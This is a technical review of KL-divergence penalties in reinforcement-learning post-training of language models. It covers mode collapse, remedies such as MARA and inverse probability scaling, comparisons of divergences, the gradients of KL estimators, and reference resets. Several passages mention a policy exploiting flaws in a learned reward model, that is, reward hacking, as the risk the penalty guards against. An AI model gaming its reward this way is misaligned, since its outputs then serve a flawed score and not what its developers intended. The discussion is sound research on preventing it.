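GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a task with two right answers. The prompt asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They used a KL penalty with a range of β values and several random seeds. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward, and all but one of those collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

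The preference for 1 fits the formula, under which an optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between 1 and 2. Such a policy would still give 2 at times but would never prefer it. Some runs nevertheless settled on 2, so something in the training process must have pushed them away from the optimum.

The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimum gives every good response the same probability. The designer picks a threshold τ for what counts as good. In each batch of samples, the algorithm takes as its anchor z the good response that is likeliest under the reference, and replaces the reward of every other good response y with

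R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The rarer a good response is under the reference, the larger its bonus, which exactly offsets its lower reference probability. For example, if β is 0.1 and two correct answers have reference probabilities of 9% and 1%, the rarer one's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.22, and the optimal policy produces both answers equally often. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

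On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. The gains on harder tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, two standard algorithms that compare several sampled answers to each prompt. The standard errors were about 0.1. Ten samples contained 4.1 distinct answers with reverse-KL MARA, 4.6 with forward-KL MARA, and about 3.9 with the standard algorithms, but diversity did not improve when measured by the meaning of the answers.

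In a drug-design test with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules and the standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569. REINVENT's molecules formed 67 structurally distinct clusters, compared with 59 for MARA's.

MARA also has a cost that these tests were not designed to measure. For high-scoring responses, it removes the reference's resistance to rare outputs, which is the part of the penalty that guards against errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives a top score to a strange string, MARA raises that string's reward further. This matters little when a program can verify the answer, and more when the reward is a learned guess. (The higher score from the second reward model is some evidence that the chat model was not just exploiting the first.)

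### When strategies earn different rewards

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, apply similar reasoning to whole strategies. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods. Their main theorem is that GRPO and two of its variants, trained without a penalty, will very probably concentrate almost all probability on one strategy per problem. The proof assumes a particular ordering of learning rate, response length and other settings, which they say typical training runs satisfy. They also prove that good accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They use the two results to explain why accuracy in long training runs can rise steadily and then drop abruptly.

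A third theorem in the same paper covers penalties. Under reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, the best strategy's share in the optimal policy can reach any level below 100% if the reward gap between it and the second-best strategy is large enough relative to β. The table gives the gap, divided by β, that guarantees a share of 1 − ε to a strategy whose share under the reference is p. In the example, a strategy's share rises from 25% under the reference to 99%. The last column gives the exact gap required, assuming that all the other strategies tie for second.

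| Penalty | Gap/β that guarantees it | Guarantee, 25% to 99% | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln[(1 − p)(1 − ε)/(pε)] | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Forward KL | (1 − p)/ε | 75 | 75 |
| Jensen–Shannon | (2 ln 2)/ε | 139 | 4.1 |

(Huang and colleagues halve the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so their bound is half the one shown.) The exact values separate the penalties more clearly than the theorem does. Jensen–Shannon loses coverage at an even smaller ratio of reward gap to β than reverse KL does, while forward KL keeps coverage up to a ratio about 13 times that of reverse KL. This is because a response whose reward is Δ below the top keeps up to β/Δ of its reference probability under forward KL, but its probability shrinks exponentially under reverse KL. At β = 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, however, the ratio is 100, which exceeds every exact value in the table, including forward KL's.

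A penalty can still work under the theorem, because for any given reward gap, a large enough β preserves several strategies, though it weakens the pull toward reward. In the experiments, GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty also collapsed late in training.

Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning, which prompts the model with four different solution methods for each problem and adds a balancing term. The term compares how much each method's correct solutions have gained in probability since training began, using the forward KL from equal shares to the methods' actual shares of the gain. The mass-covering argument applies here because the target is explicit and has several peaks. On AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO, whether or not GRPO included a KL penalty. Adding only the prompts to GRPO left its score at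 43.3%, so the improvement came from the balancing term.

### Does maximizing expected reward cause the collapse?

The runs that settled on 2 suggest looking at how training moves, as well as where it should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to the average reward itself. Suppose a policy assigns each outcome an adjustable score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Exact gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

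d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where the advantage a_i is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% and a wrong answer 50%. Solving the equation shows that the odds between the two correct answers start at 1.5 to 1, then reach about 4.8 to 1 at 99% accuracy and about 13 to 1 at 99.9%. This drift requires some answer to earn less reward than the others. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and exact updates would not change the odds.

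In the idealized case, a KL penalty does more than oppose this pressure, which is all that Sinha and colleagues argue it does. With any positive β, exact updates stop only at the optimum, where the two correct answers are back at their reference odds. But when β is small, the penalty pulls back only weakly, and real training may end long before it takes effect. Real training also works from random samples, so an early run of 2s could give that answer a lead, which the feedback then enlarges. This would explain the runs that GX-Chen and colleagues' formula does not. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suspected the update rule and proposed a variant that moves the policy only a fixed amount for a fixed reward, with mixed results in neural networks.

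Sinha and colleagues' own correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. This cancels the multiplier, so the policy settles on probabilities proportional to rewards. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, while keeping a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. With groups of four samples instead of 16, the share on causal graphs fell to 18%.

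Their drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, they report that REINVENT found one molecule above the lower reward threshold in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues, using reward functions adapted from the same source, report that REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The REINVENT baseline in the later paper may have been weak.

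Proportional probabilities aren't always desirable either. If one excellent response earns a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the mediocre ones together get 99% of the probability. The method suits tasks where an answer is either right or wrong and the distinct outcomes are few enough to count.

### Where the textbook picture still holds

Pretraining fits a language model directly to a body of text, and its loss is the forward KL from the data to the model, plus a constant. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to any sequence in the data, so the model has to cover all of it. The mass-covering description is accurate here, where the data are the target.

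Reverse KL also seeks one mode when a policy is too simple to represent the optimum. For example, a controller that draws each action from a single Gaussian cannot represent both choices when steering left or right around an obstacle is equally good. Reverse KL selects one, which is usually better than averaging the two and driving into the obstacle. This selection also follows from the objective, since the theorem in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* implies that, under a reverse KL penalty, the best policy in a limited class is the one with the smallest reverse KL to the optimum.

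Flexible models can show the same behavior if training stops early. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that minimizing reverse KL can concentrate probability on a subset of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps, even when the model could represent the whole target. The paper describes this speed as an advantage when the aim is to move a model quickly toward preferred responses. So two divergences with the same optimum can produce different models after equally short training.

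## How do divergences compare on quality, diversity and retained skills?

To isolate the effect of a divergence, an experiment has to change only the divergence and keep the starting model, the penalty strength and the source of the samples fixed. Many published comparisons also change at least one of these. The early comparisons, from 2023, used models that are small and old by current standards, and those from 2025 and 2026 cover reasoning models.

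### The first comparisons, in 2023

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) came close to a controlled test. It fixed a target distribution p and trained copies of one language model to match it, measuring the mismatch with forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon or total variation. In its method, f-DPG, the model writes texts, and each text y gets a pseudo-reward of −f′(π(y)/p(y)), where π is the model's distribution. For forward KL this is p(y)/π(y), which is very large for texts the model writes too rarely. For reverse KL it is log(p(y)/π(y)) minus a constant, which is very negative for texts the target almost rules out.

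Go and colleagues used GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, for most of their thirteen tasks. In one task, the target was the reverse KL optimum for positive sentiment at β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text. The resulting model came closest to the target in reverse KL but did poorly on the other three measures, while training with each of the other divergences brought the model closer to the target on all four. In another task, the text had to contain a given word, such as "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in a thousand. Forward KL did worst on this task, even when they measured the result in forward KL.

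One study concludes that no divergence is best everywhere. Reverse KL tended to give high scores and low diversity, forward KL tended to give low scores and high diversity, and Jensen–Shannon consistently lay on the frontier of the trade-off between score and diversity. On the sentiment task, the ranking stayed the same as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters.

Within each comparison, the target and the source of the samples were the same, so the divergence explains these differences, though not necessarily by changing the best achievable policy. When Go and colleagues repeated the test with a target that the model could represent exactly, forward KL still lagged, with very noisy pseudo-rewards, and reverse KL lost variety early but later recovered it. In that test, the divergences differed mainly in how training proceeded.

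Wang and colleagues compared divergences in f-DPO, their generalization of DPO, by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on human comparisons of chatbot responses. The table gives the model's accuracy on those comparisons, where guessing would score 50%, and the share of distinct word pairs in 25 responses to each prompt. The last column gives the implied reward gap when the preferred response keeps its original probability and the rejected one becomes e⁵ (about 148) times less likely. I calculated it from the f-DPO formula at β = 0.1.

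| Divergence | Accuracy | Distinct word pairs | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.159 | 0.43 |
| α-divergence, halfway between the KLs | 61.7% | 0.206 | 2.24 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.210 | 14.7 |

Reverse KL was the most accurate and least varied, while forward KL was the least accurate and most varied. But the forward KL model was barely better than guessing, so it may have stayed varied because it had learned little. The last column suggests why it learned so little. Reverse KL's gap of 0.50 corresponds to a 62% chance that people prefer the better response, so the model can still learn a lot from that pair. Forward KL's gap of 14.7 corresponds to near certainty, so training on the pair practically stops. For this pair, forward KL would need a β about 30 times smaller to give the same gap as reverse KL. Wang and colleagues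 took their training settings from the original DPO work, so their result may be due as much to β as to the divergence.

### Why pass@1 and pass@k can disagree

Later comparisons mostly concern models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Researchers score these models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

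Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and a second problem 10% of the time, using an unusual method for the second. Averaged over both problems, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@32 is 98%. Training then raises the first rate to 95% but eliminates the unusual method, so the second rate falls to zero. Pass@1 nearly doubles, to 47.5%, but pass@32 drops to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

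However, a model can achieve a high pass@k even if it solves each problem in only one way. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) therefore measures the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Its benchmark, ModeBench, covers five kinds of task in which a program can both check an answer and identify which solution it is. On one set of graph-coloring problems, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 distinct colorings on average. Training the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms reduced this measure of variety in 14 of 15 comparisons.

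### A theorem prover trained with many divergences

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, the most systematic of these comparisons, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. Their target is the starting model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed, which is also what the reverse KL optimum approaches as β goes to zero. Their method, α-DPG, moves the model toward this target using a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1.

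The table gives results on 200 unseen problems, with 256 attempts at each. The last column is the entropy of the model's choice of lemmas, where higher entropy means more varied choices.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse KL at β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
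| GRPO, extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Within α-DPG, only α changes, and it moves the model from broad coverage to high accuracy. A result that Kruszewski and colleagues prove helps to explain this. If a is the probability of a correct proof, the divergence from the target is

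D_α(π, p) = (1 − a^α)/(α(1 − α)) + a^α · D_α(π_correct, p)

The first term penalizes wrong proofs, and the second penalizes a poor match to the target among correct proofs, where π_correct is the policy's distribution over correct proofs only. For example, suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time and has lost half of the target's correct proofs, by probability, while keeping the rest in proportion. At α = 0.25 the first term is 0.45 and the second is 2.0, so the lost proofs are penalized more than the wrong ones. At α = 0.999 the terms are 300 and 0.49, so training is almost pure reward maximization. The last row of the table is therefore closer, in both its objective and its results, to GRPO without a penalty than to GRPO with a reverse KL penalty.

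A larger β recovers most of the lost coverage without changing the divergence. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lifted GRPO's pass@256 by six points, to within 1.5 points of the best α-DPG model, a difference of three problems out of 200. It also preserved slightly more variety in lemmas. Giving extra credit for unlikely proofs produced nearly the same scores as α = 0.9, although that run also used different batch settings. The table includes only one strong reverse KL penalty, which is not enough to tell whether tuning β would produce the same frontier as tuning α.

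The optimal policies do not explain these scores either. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL optimum multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, which would raise a 1% success rate on a problem to more than 99%. The trained model averaged 60.7% on the test problems, so either training stopped well short of the optimum or the gains did not carry over to new problems. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence causes the loss of diversity, but they leave open whether it does so by changing how training proceeds or by changing the best policy the network can represent. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually during a run.

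### Adding a target to GRPO

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li et al.) keeps GRPO and adds a second loss. For each group of sampled answers, it sets target probabilities proportional to exp(reward/α), so higher-scoring answers get more probability. (Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the divergence family above.) The second loss compares these targets with the model's relative probabilities for the same answers.

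Researchers tested GRPO with an added loss on hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes through many cities, and scored each solution against one from a conventional solver. For problems given as text, the average score was 43.9% with the added loss and 40.1% with GRPO alone; for problems given as images, it was 43.1% and 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

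Li and colleagues present the added loss as an approximation to forward KL, but for stability they train on the squared difference between the two distributions. Their table comparing this loss with Jensen–Shannon seems to set results on text problems against results on image problems, so it doesn't establish which is better. They mainly compare training with and without the extra target. They also report that the model with the added loss had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO, so its better solutions don't prove greater variety.

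The added loss also can't preserve a method that has stopped appearing in the samples. All the samples come from the current policy, so the loss has no example of that method to reinforce.

### Forward KL or stored answers?

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sample answers from the starting model before training and divide the prompts into those the model has mastered and those it has not. They apply no penalty on unmastered prompts. On mastered ones, they penalize either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated from a stored correct answer. They report that both versions beat GRPO on pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries for Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

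Li, Zhou and colleagues credit mass-covering divergences for the improvement. However, forward KL on a stored answer equals the ordinary supervised training loss on that answer, up to a constant, and they describe their method as a form of rehearsal. The method changes the divergence, the source of the samples and the prompts that carry a penalty at once. Experiments could separate these effects by applying reverse KL only to the mastered prompts, or by training on the stored answers while keeping the usual reverse KL penalty on all prompts.

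d'Aliberti and colleagues provide some evidence on the source of the samples. Their method stores one example of each distinct correct solution that the model finds during training, then keeps training on all of them with equal weight. Apart from an adjustment for length, this minimizes the forward KL from an even distribution over the stored solutions. They compared it with the usual KL penalty at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives two of the tasks, with the penalty at β = 0.3.

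| Task | Method | Chance that two correct answers differ | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients for a snack | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Choosing ingredients for a snack | Stored solutions | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Algebra | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra | Stored solutions | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The KL penalty did better on the snack task, where the starting model was already varied (0.91). In algebra, a penalty strong enough to keep some variety also made the model perform poorly. On graph coloring, no tested penalty strength (β) matched the tradeoff between accuracy and variety achieved with stored solutions. The penalty can preserve variety the starting model already has, but stored solutions can also preserve what the model finds later.

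The weighting of stored solutions also affected diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted each solution equally, instead of by how often the model had found it, eight attempts produced about 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem, with no detectable change in pass@8. The form of the loss was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the target.

Training can also preserve variety without stored answers. On AMC23, a mathematics competition, pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. It was 85.0% when d'Aliberti and colleagues added stored answers. MaxRL, an algorithm that gives each correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare, also scored 85.0% in a single run, without stored answers or a new divergence.

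### Does staying close prevent forgetting?

Models can lose old skills as well as alternative solutions. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The reverse KL models did even worse on tasks outside the training domain.

A rare skill can disappear while reverse KL barely rises. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, so that 256 attempts almost always include a correct answer. If that rate falls a hundredfold, to 0.05%, and the probabilities of all other answers rise in proportion, the chance of success in 256 attempts drops to 12%. The reverse KL from the old policy to the new one on that prompt is 0.048 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

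Forward KL is 0.182 nats for the same change, nearly four times as much, so making β about four times larger would make the reverse KL penalty about as large here. The two differ fundamentally only if the skill's probability falls to zero, when forward KL becomes infinite and reverse KL rises no higher than 0.051 nats.

A small enough divergence limits how much of a skill a model can lose. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL in either direction is 0.02 nats, the probability of solving a given problem can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which offers no protection. Ziegler and colleagues set even higher targets, of 6 and 10 nats, for the models they trained to write vivid and cheerful text.

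The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which developers measure the divergence, which in training are usually prompts for the new task. Because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, training it on mathematics problems can also change how it translates, and it can drift much further from its reference on translation than on mathematics. A low average KL during training is therefore weak evidence that other skills are intact, whichever divergence the penalty uses. To protect a particular skill, developers can also apply the penalty to prompts that use it, as Li, Zhou and colleagues do for problems the model has already mastered.

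Staying closer to the original model tends to preserve more of its abilities. Kruszewski and colleagues found that only three problems became unsolvable in 256 attempts under GRPO with β = 0.1, and the same number did under α-DPG with α = 0.25. Many more became unsolvable under GRPO without a penalty. Wang and colleagues trained models with several divergences at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration worsened during training, but less with a larger β.

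## Does training code penalize the divergence it names?

Most papers on training language models name reverse KL as the penalty, but their code often follows the gradient of something else. The mismatch arises because developers have to estimate the KL divergence between two language models. Calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens each. Developers instead estimate it from responses the policy has just generated, and the gradient of an estimate can be wrong even when the estimate is right on average.

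### Three estimators

For a response y sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the density ratio. Three estimators are in common use, all from an informal post by the researcher John Schulman:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because r averages to 1 over those responses. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of k2 differs slightly from the reverse KL, but is close when the two policies are similar.

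The table applies all three to policy A from the cat example.

| | "cat" | "kitten" | "table" | Average over the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Policy probability | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| k1 | 0.470 | 0 | −1.386 | 0.237 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.961 | 0.184 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0 | 1.614 | 0.237 |

### In the reward or in the loss

When training changes the policy, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons. The value of k on each response changes, and so does the frequency of each response. The full gradient has a term for each:

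∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Training code usually computes only one of the two terms. If the code adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and returns the first term. If the code subtracts βk from the reward as a plain number, the reinforcement learning update computes the second.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the effect of each estimator in the loss. The derivation uses the fact that ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

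- For k1, the gradient on each response is ∇log π, which averages to zero. The penalty has no effect except to add noise.
- For k2, it is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π. This equals k1 ∇log π, the second term for k1. Since k1's first term is zero, the result is the exact gradient of reverse KL.
- For k3, it is (1 − r) ∇log π, which averages to −E[r ∇log π]. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, so this equals −E_ref[∇log π], the gradient of forward KL.

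(Tang and Munos call this last divergence "reverse" because it reverses the order they started with. It is D_KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL.)

The table applies these results to policy A, giving the average push on each answer's logit for β = 1 and a learning rate of 1. A working penalty should push "cat" down and "table" up.

| Estimator and placement | "cat" | "kitten" | "table" | Penalty in effect |
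|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| k2 in the loss | −0.19 | +0.02 | +0.16 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | Forward KL |
| k1 in the reward | −0.19 | +0.02 | +0.16 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the reward | +0.11 | +0.02 | −0.14 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

In the last row, the k3 penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The policy already answers "table" too rarely, and each "table" answer receives a penalty of 1.614, which makes it rarer still. With k1, the same answer receives a bonus of 1.386.

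### What GRPO penalizes

GRPO's loss usually includes k3. Papers that use it describe the term as a reverse KL penalty, but its average gradient is that of forward KL. For a one-step choice, training therefore moves the model toward the forward KL optimum. Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible outcomes. As they used more samples per update, training with k3 ended closer to the forward KL optimum, while its distance from the reverse KL optimum stopped shrinking. An experiment that compares "reverse KL" with forward KL may have tested forward KL twice if it used GRPO's standard loss as the reverse KL penalty.

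With language models, the penalty matches forward KL less closely because GRPO applies k3 to each token separately. The loss compares the two models' next-token probabilities after openings generated by the policy, whereas a forward KL between whole responses would use openings generated by the reference. The penalty therefore has little effect on what follows an opening that the policy has nearly stopped generating. Even when the gradient for each token is correct, a token-by-token loss also does not account for how an early token changes the divergence at later ones.

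Sampling noise weakens the protection further. Suppose policy A's chance of answering "table" fell to one in 1,000. The average push back toward "table" would still be about 0.40, but almost all of it would come from rare samples of "table", each weighted about 400. A typical batch would contain none and so exert almost no pull. The k2 gradient would weight each of those samples by only 6. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, blames these unbounded weights for noisy updates and unstable training in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

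DeepSeek fixes this by multiplying k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the sample. The ratio corrects for changes to the policy since then. Even when the two versions are identical, the ratio affects the gradient, because its value is 1 but its gradient is ∇log π, which restores the missing second term. This gives a correct gradient for the reverse KL at each token.

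### Does the error matter in practice?

Using k3 in the loss instead of the correct gradient matters little when the policy stays close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems with each method. Both methods reached about the same reward at any given distance from the reference. Tang and Munos then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL between them. The two models started far apart, and k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence. Gradients that also accounted for the effect of early tokens on later ones reduced it faster.

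In the broadest comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. They tested four β values from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every β, as its reversed push would suggest. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at three of the four values for Llama and at some for Qwen. The researchers suspect that the noise this term adds is the cause. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

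Of those two, k1 in the reward scored higher on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training data. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). A correct gradient helped both models, but the results don't establish that it helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

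Another test separated the effect of k3's values from the effect of its gradient. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient. At β = 0.1, this beat GRPO's usual setup, which puts k3 in the loss alone, and it scored highest of any configuration on the science questions. k3's values therefore cannot explain the usual setup's low scores.

They could still be due partly to the strength of the penalty. Shah and colleagues compared the configurations at equal β, and forward and reverse KL can exert very different pressure at the same β. Raising β lowered scores under both stable configurations, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. If k3 in the loss held the model more tightly, a smaller β might have closed some of the gap. (The forward KL from the reference did stay lower in those runs, though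 the researchers say this doesn't directly explain the scores.)

The preferred estimator also depends on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) covers models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage. The exact probability of a passage is unavailable for these models and has to be approximated, and k3 contains an exponential that magnifies the approximation errors. On Sudoku puzzles, training was stable only with k2.

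### The reference and the previous policy

Even a correctly computed KL penalty may not keep the model near a trusted reference, because training code also compares the policy with recent versions of itself. Developers typically generate a large batch of responses and use it for several updates. During those updates, GRPO clips the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This removes the incentive to move a token's probability further than that. Clipping keeps the updates accurate, since the batch provides little information about a policy far from π_old.

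Limiting how far a model moves in each step does not limit how far it moves in total. If a token became 20% more likely with every batch, it would be about 9,100 times as likely after 50 batches. A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference would continue to apply to the whole change.

The same formulas can measure divergence from the original model or from a more recent version of the policy. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that limiting k3 relative to the previous policy is equivalent to clipping the probability ratio at suitable bounds. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures KL from whichever version of the policy generated the data, so the method needs no separate reference model. It suits agents whose tasks take minutes, because their data often come from outdated versions of the policy. The method is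 mathematically KL regularization, but it does not tie the final policy to the original model.

These penalties can still be essential for stable training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the model version that generated each batch. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit from penalizing divergence from the original model when the training data came from versions several updates old.

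### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep a reference but periodically replace it with the current policy. Under a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimum of the first stage is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the optimum of the second stage is proportional to π_ref exp(2R/β), and the optimum of stage i is proportional to π_ref exp(iR/β). This is the optimum of a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore lead to the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.01, if each stage runs to completion.

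Training methods with the same optima can still perform differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with a penalty of β/i toward a fixed reference, which has the same sequence of optima. The shrinking penalty did better than a constant one, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous stage.

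Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for resets. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A reverse KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the decline only after the best response has become very rare. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. The theorem concerns a worst case, so it doesn't establish how often ordinary training stalls for this reason.

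### What current recipes do

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six projects that dropped it: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found the penalty unnecessary in large-scale training and saw that it limited the growth of response length. In Skywork-OR1's tests, the penalty soon pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Shah and colleagues add that DAPO's developers wanted more exploration and wanted to save the memory used by the second model that a penalty requires. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

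*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues for keeping the KL penalty. It says the case for removing the penalty often rests on models that have had no supervised fine-tuning and so need to change a great deal. NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model could already reason coherently, and the researchers found that a small penalty (β = 0.0001, with k3 in the loss) kept its answers varied and its training stable. The penalty also came to dominate the loss over time, so they reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising. At such a small β, the penalty for a reverse KL of 100 nats would equal only 0.01 of reward. However, k3 can give a weight of 10,000 to a token that has become 10,000 times rarer, which is enough to cancel the small β.

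After the first reset, scores recovered and kept improving with the other settings unchanged. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, so the new reference may not be the only cause of the improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reset the reference every 400 steps when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.001.

By the time of *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek had kept the penalty, corrected its gradient and begun to vary its strength by subject. The paper reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This fits the penalty's purpose of limiting how far a model can exploit flaws in its reward, since a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

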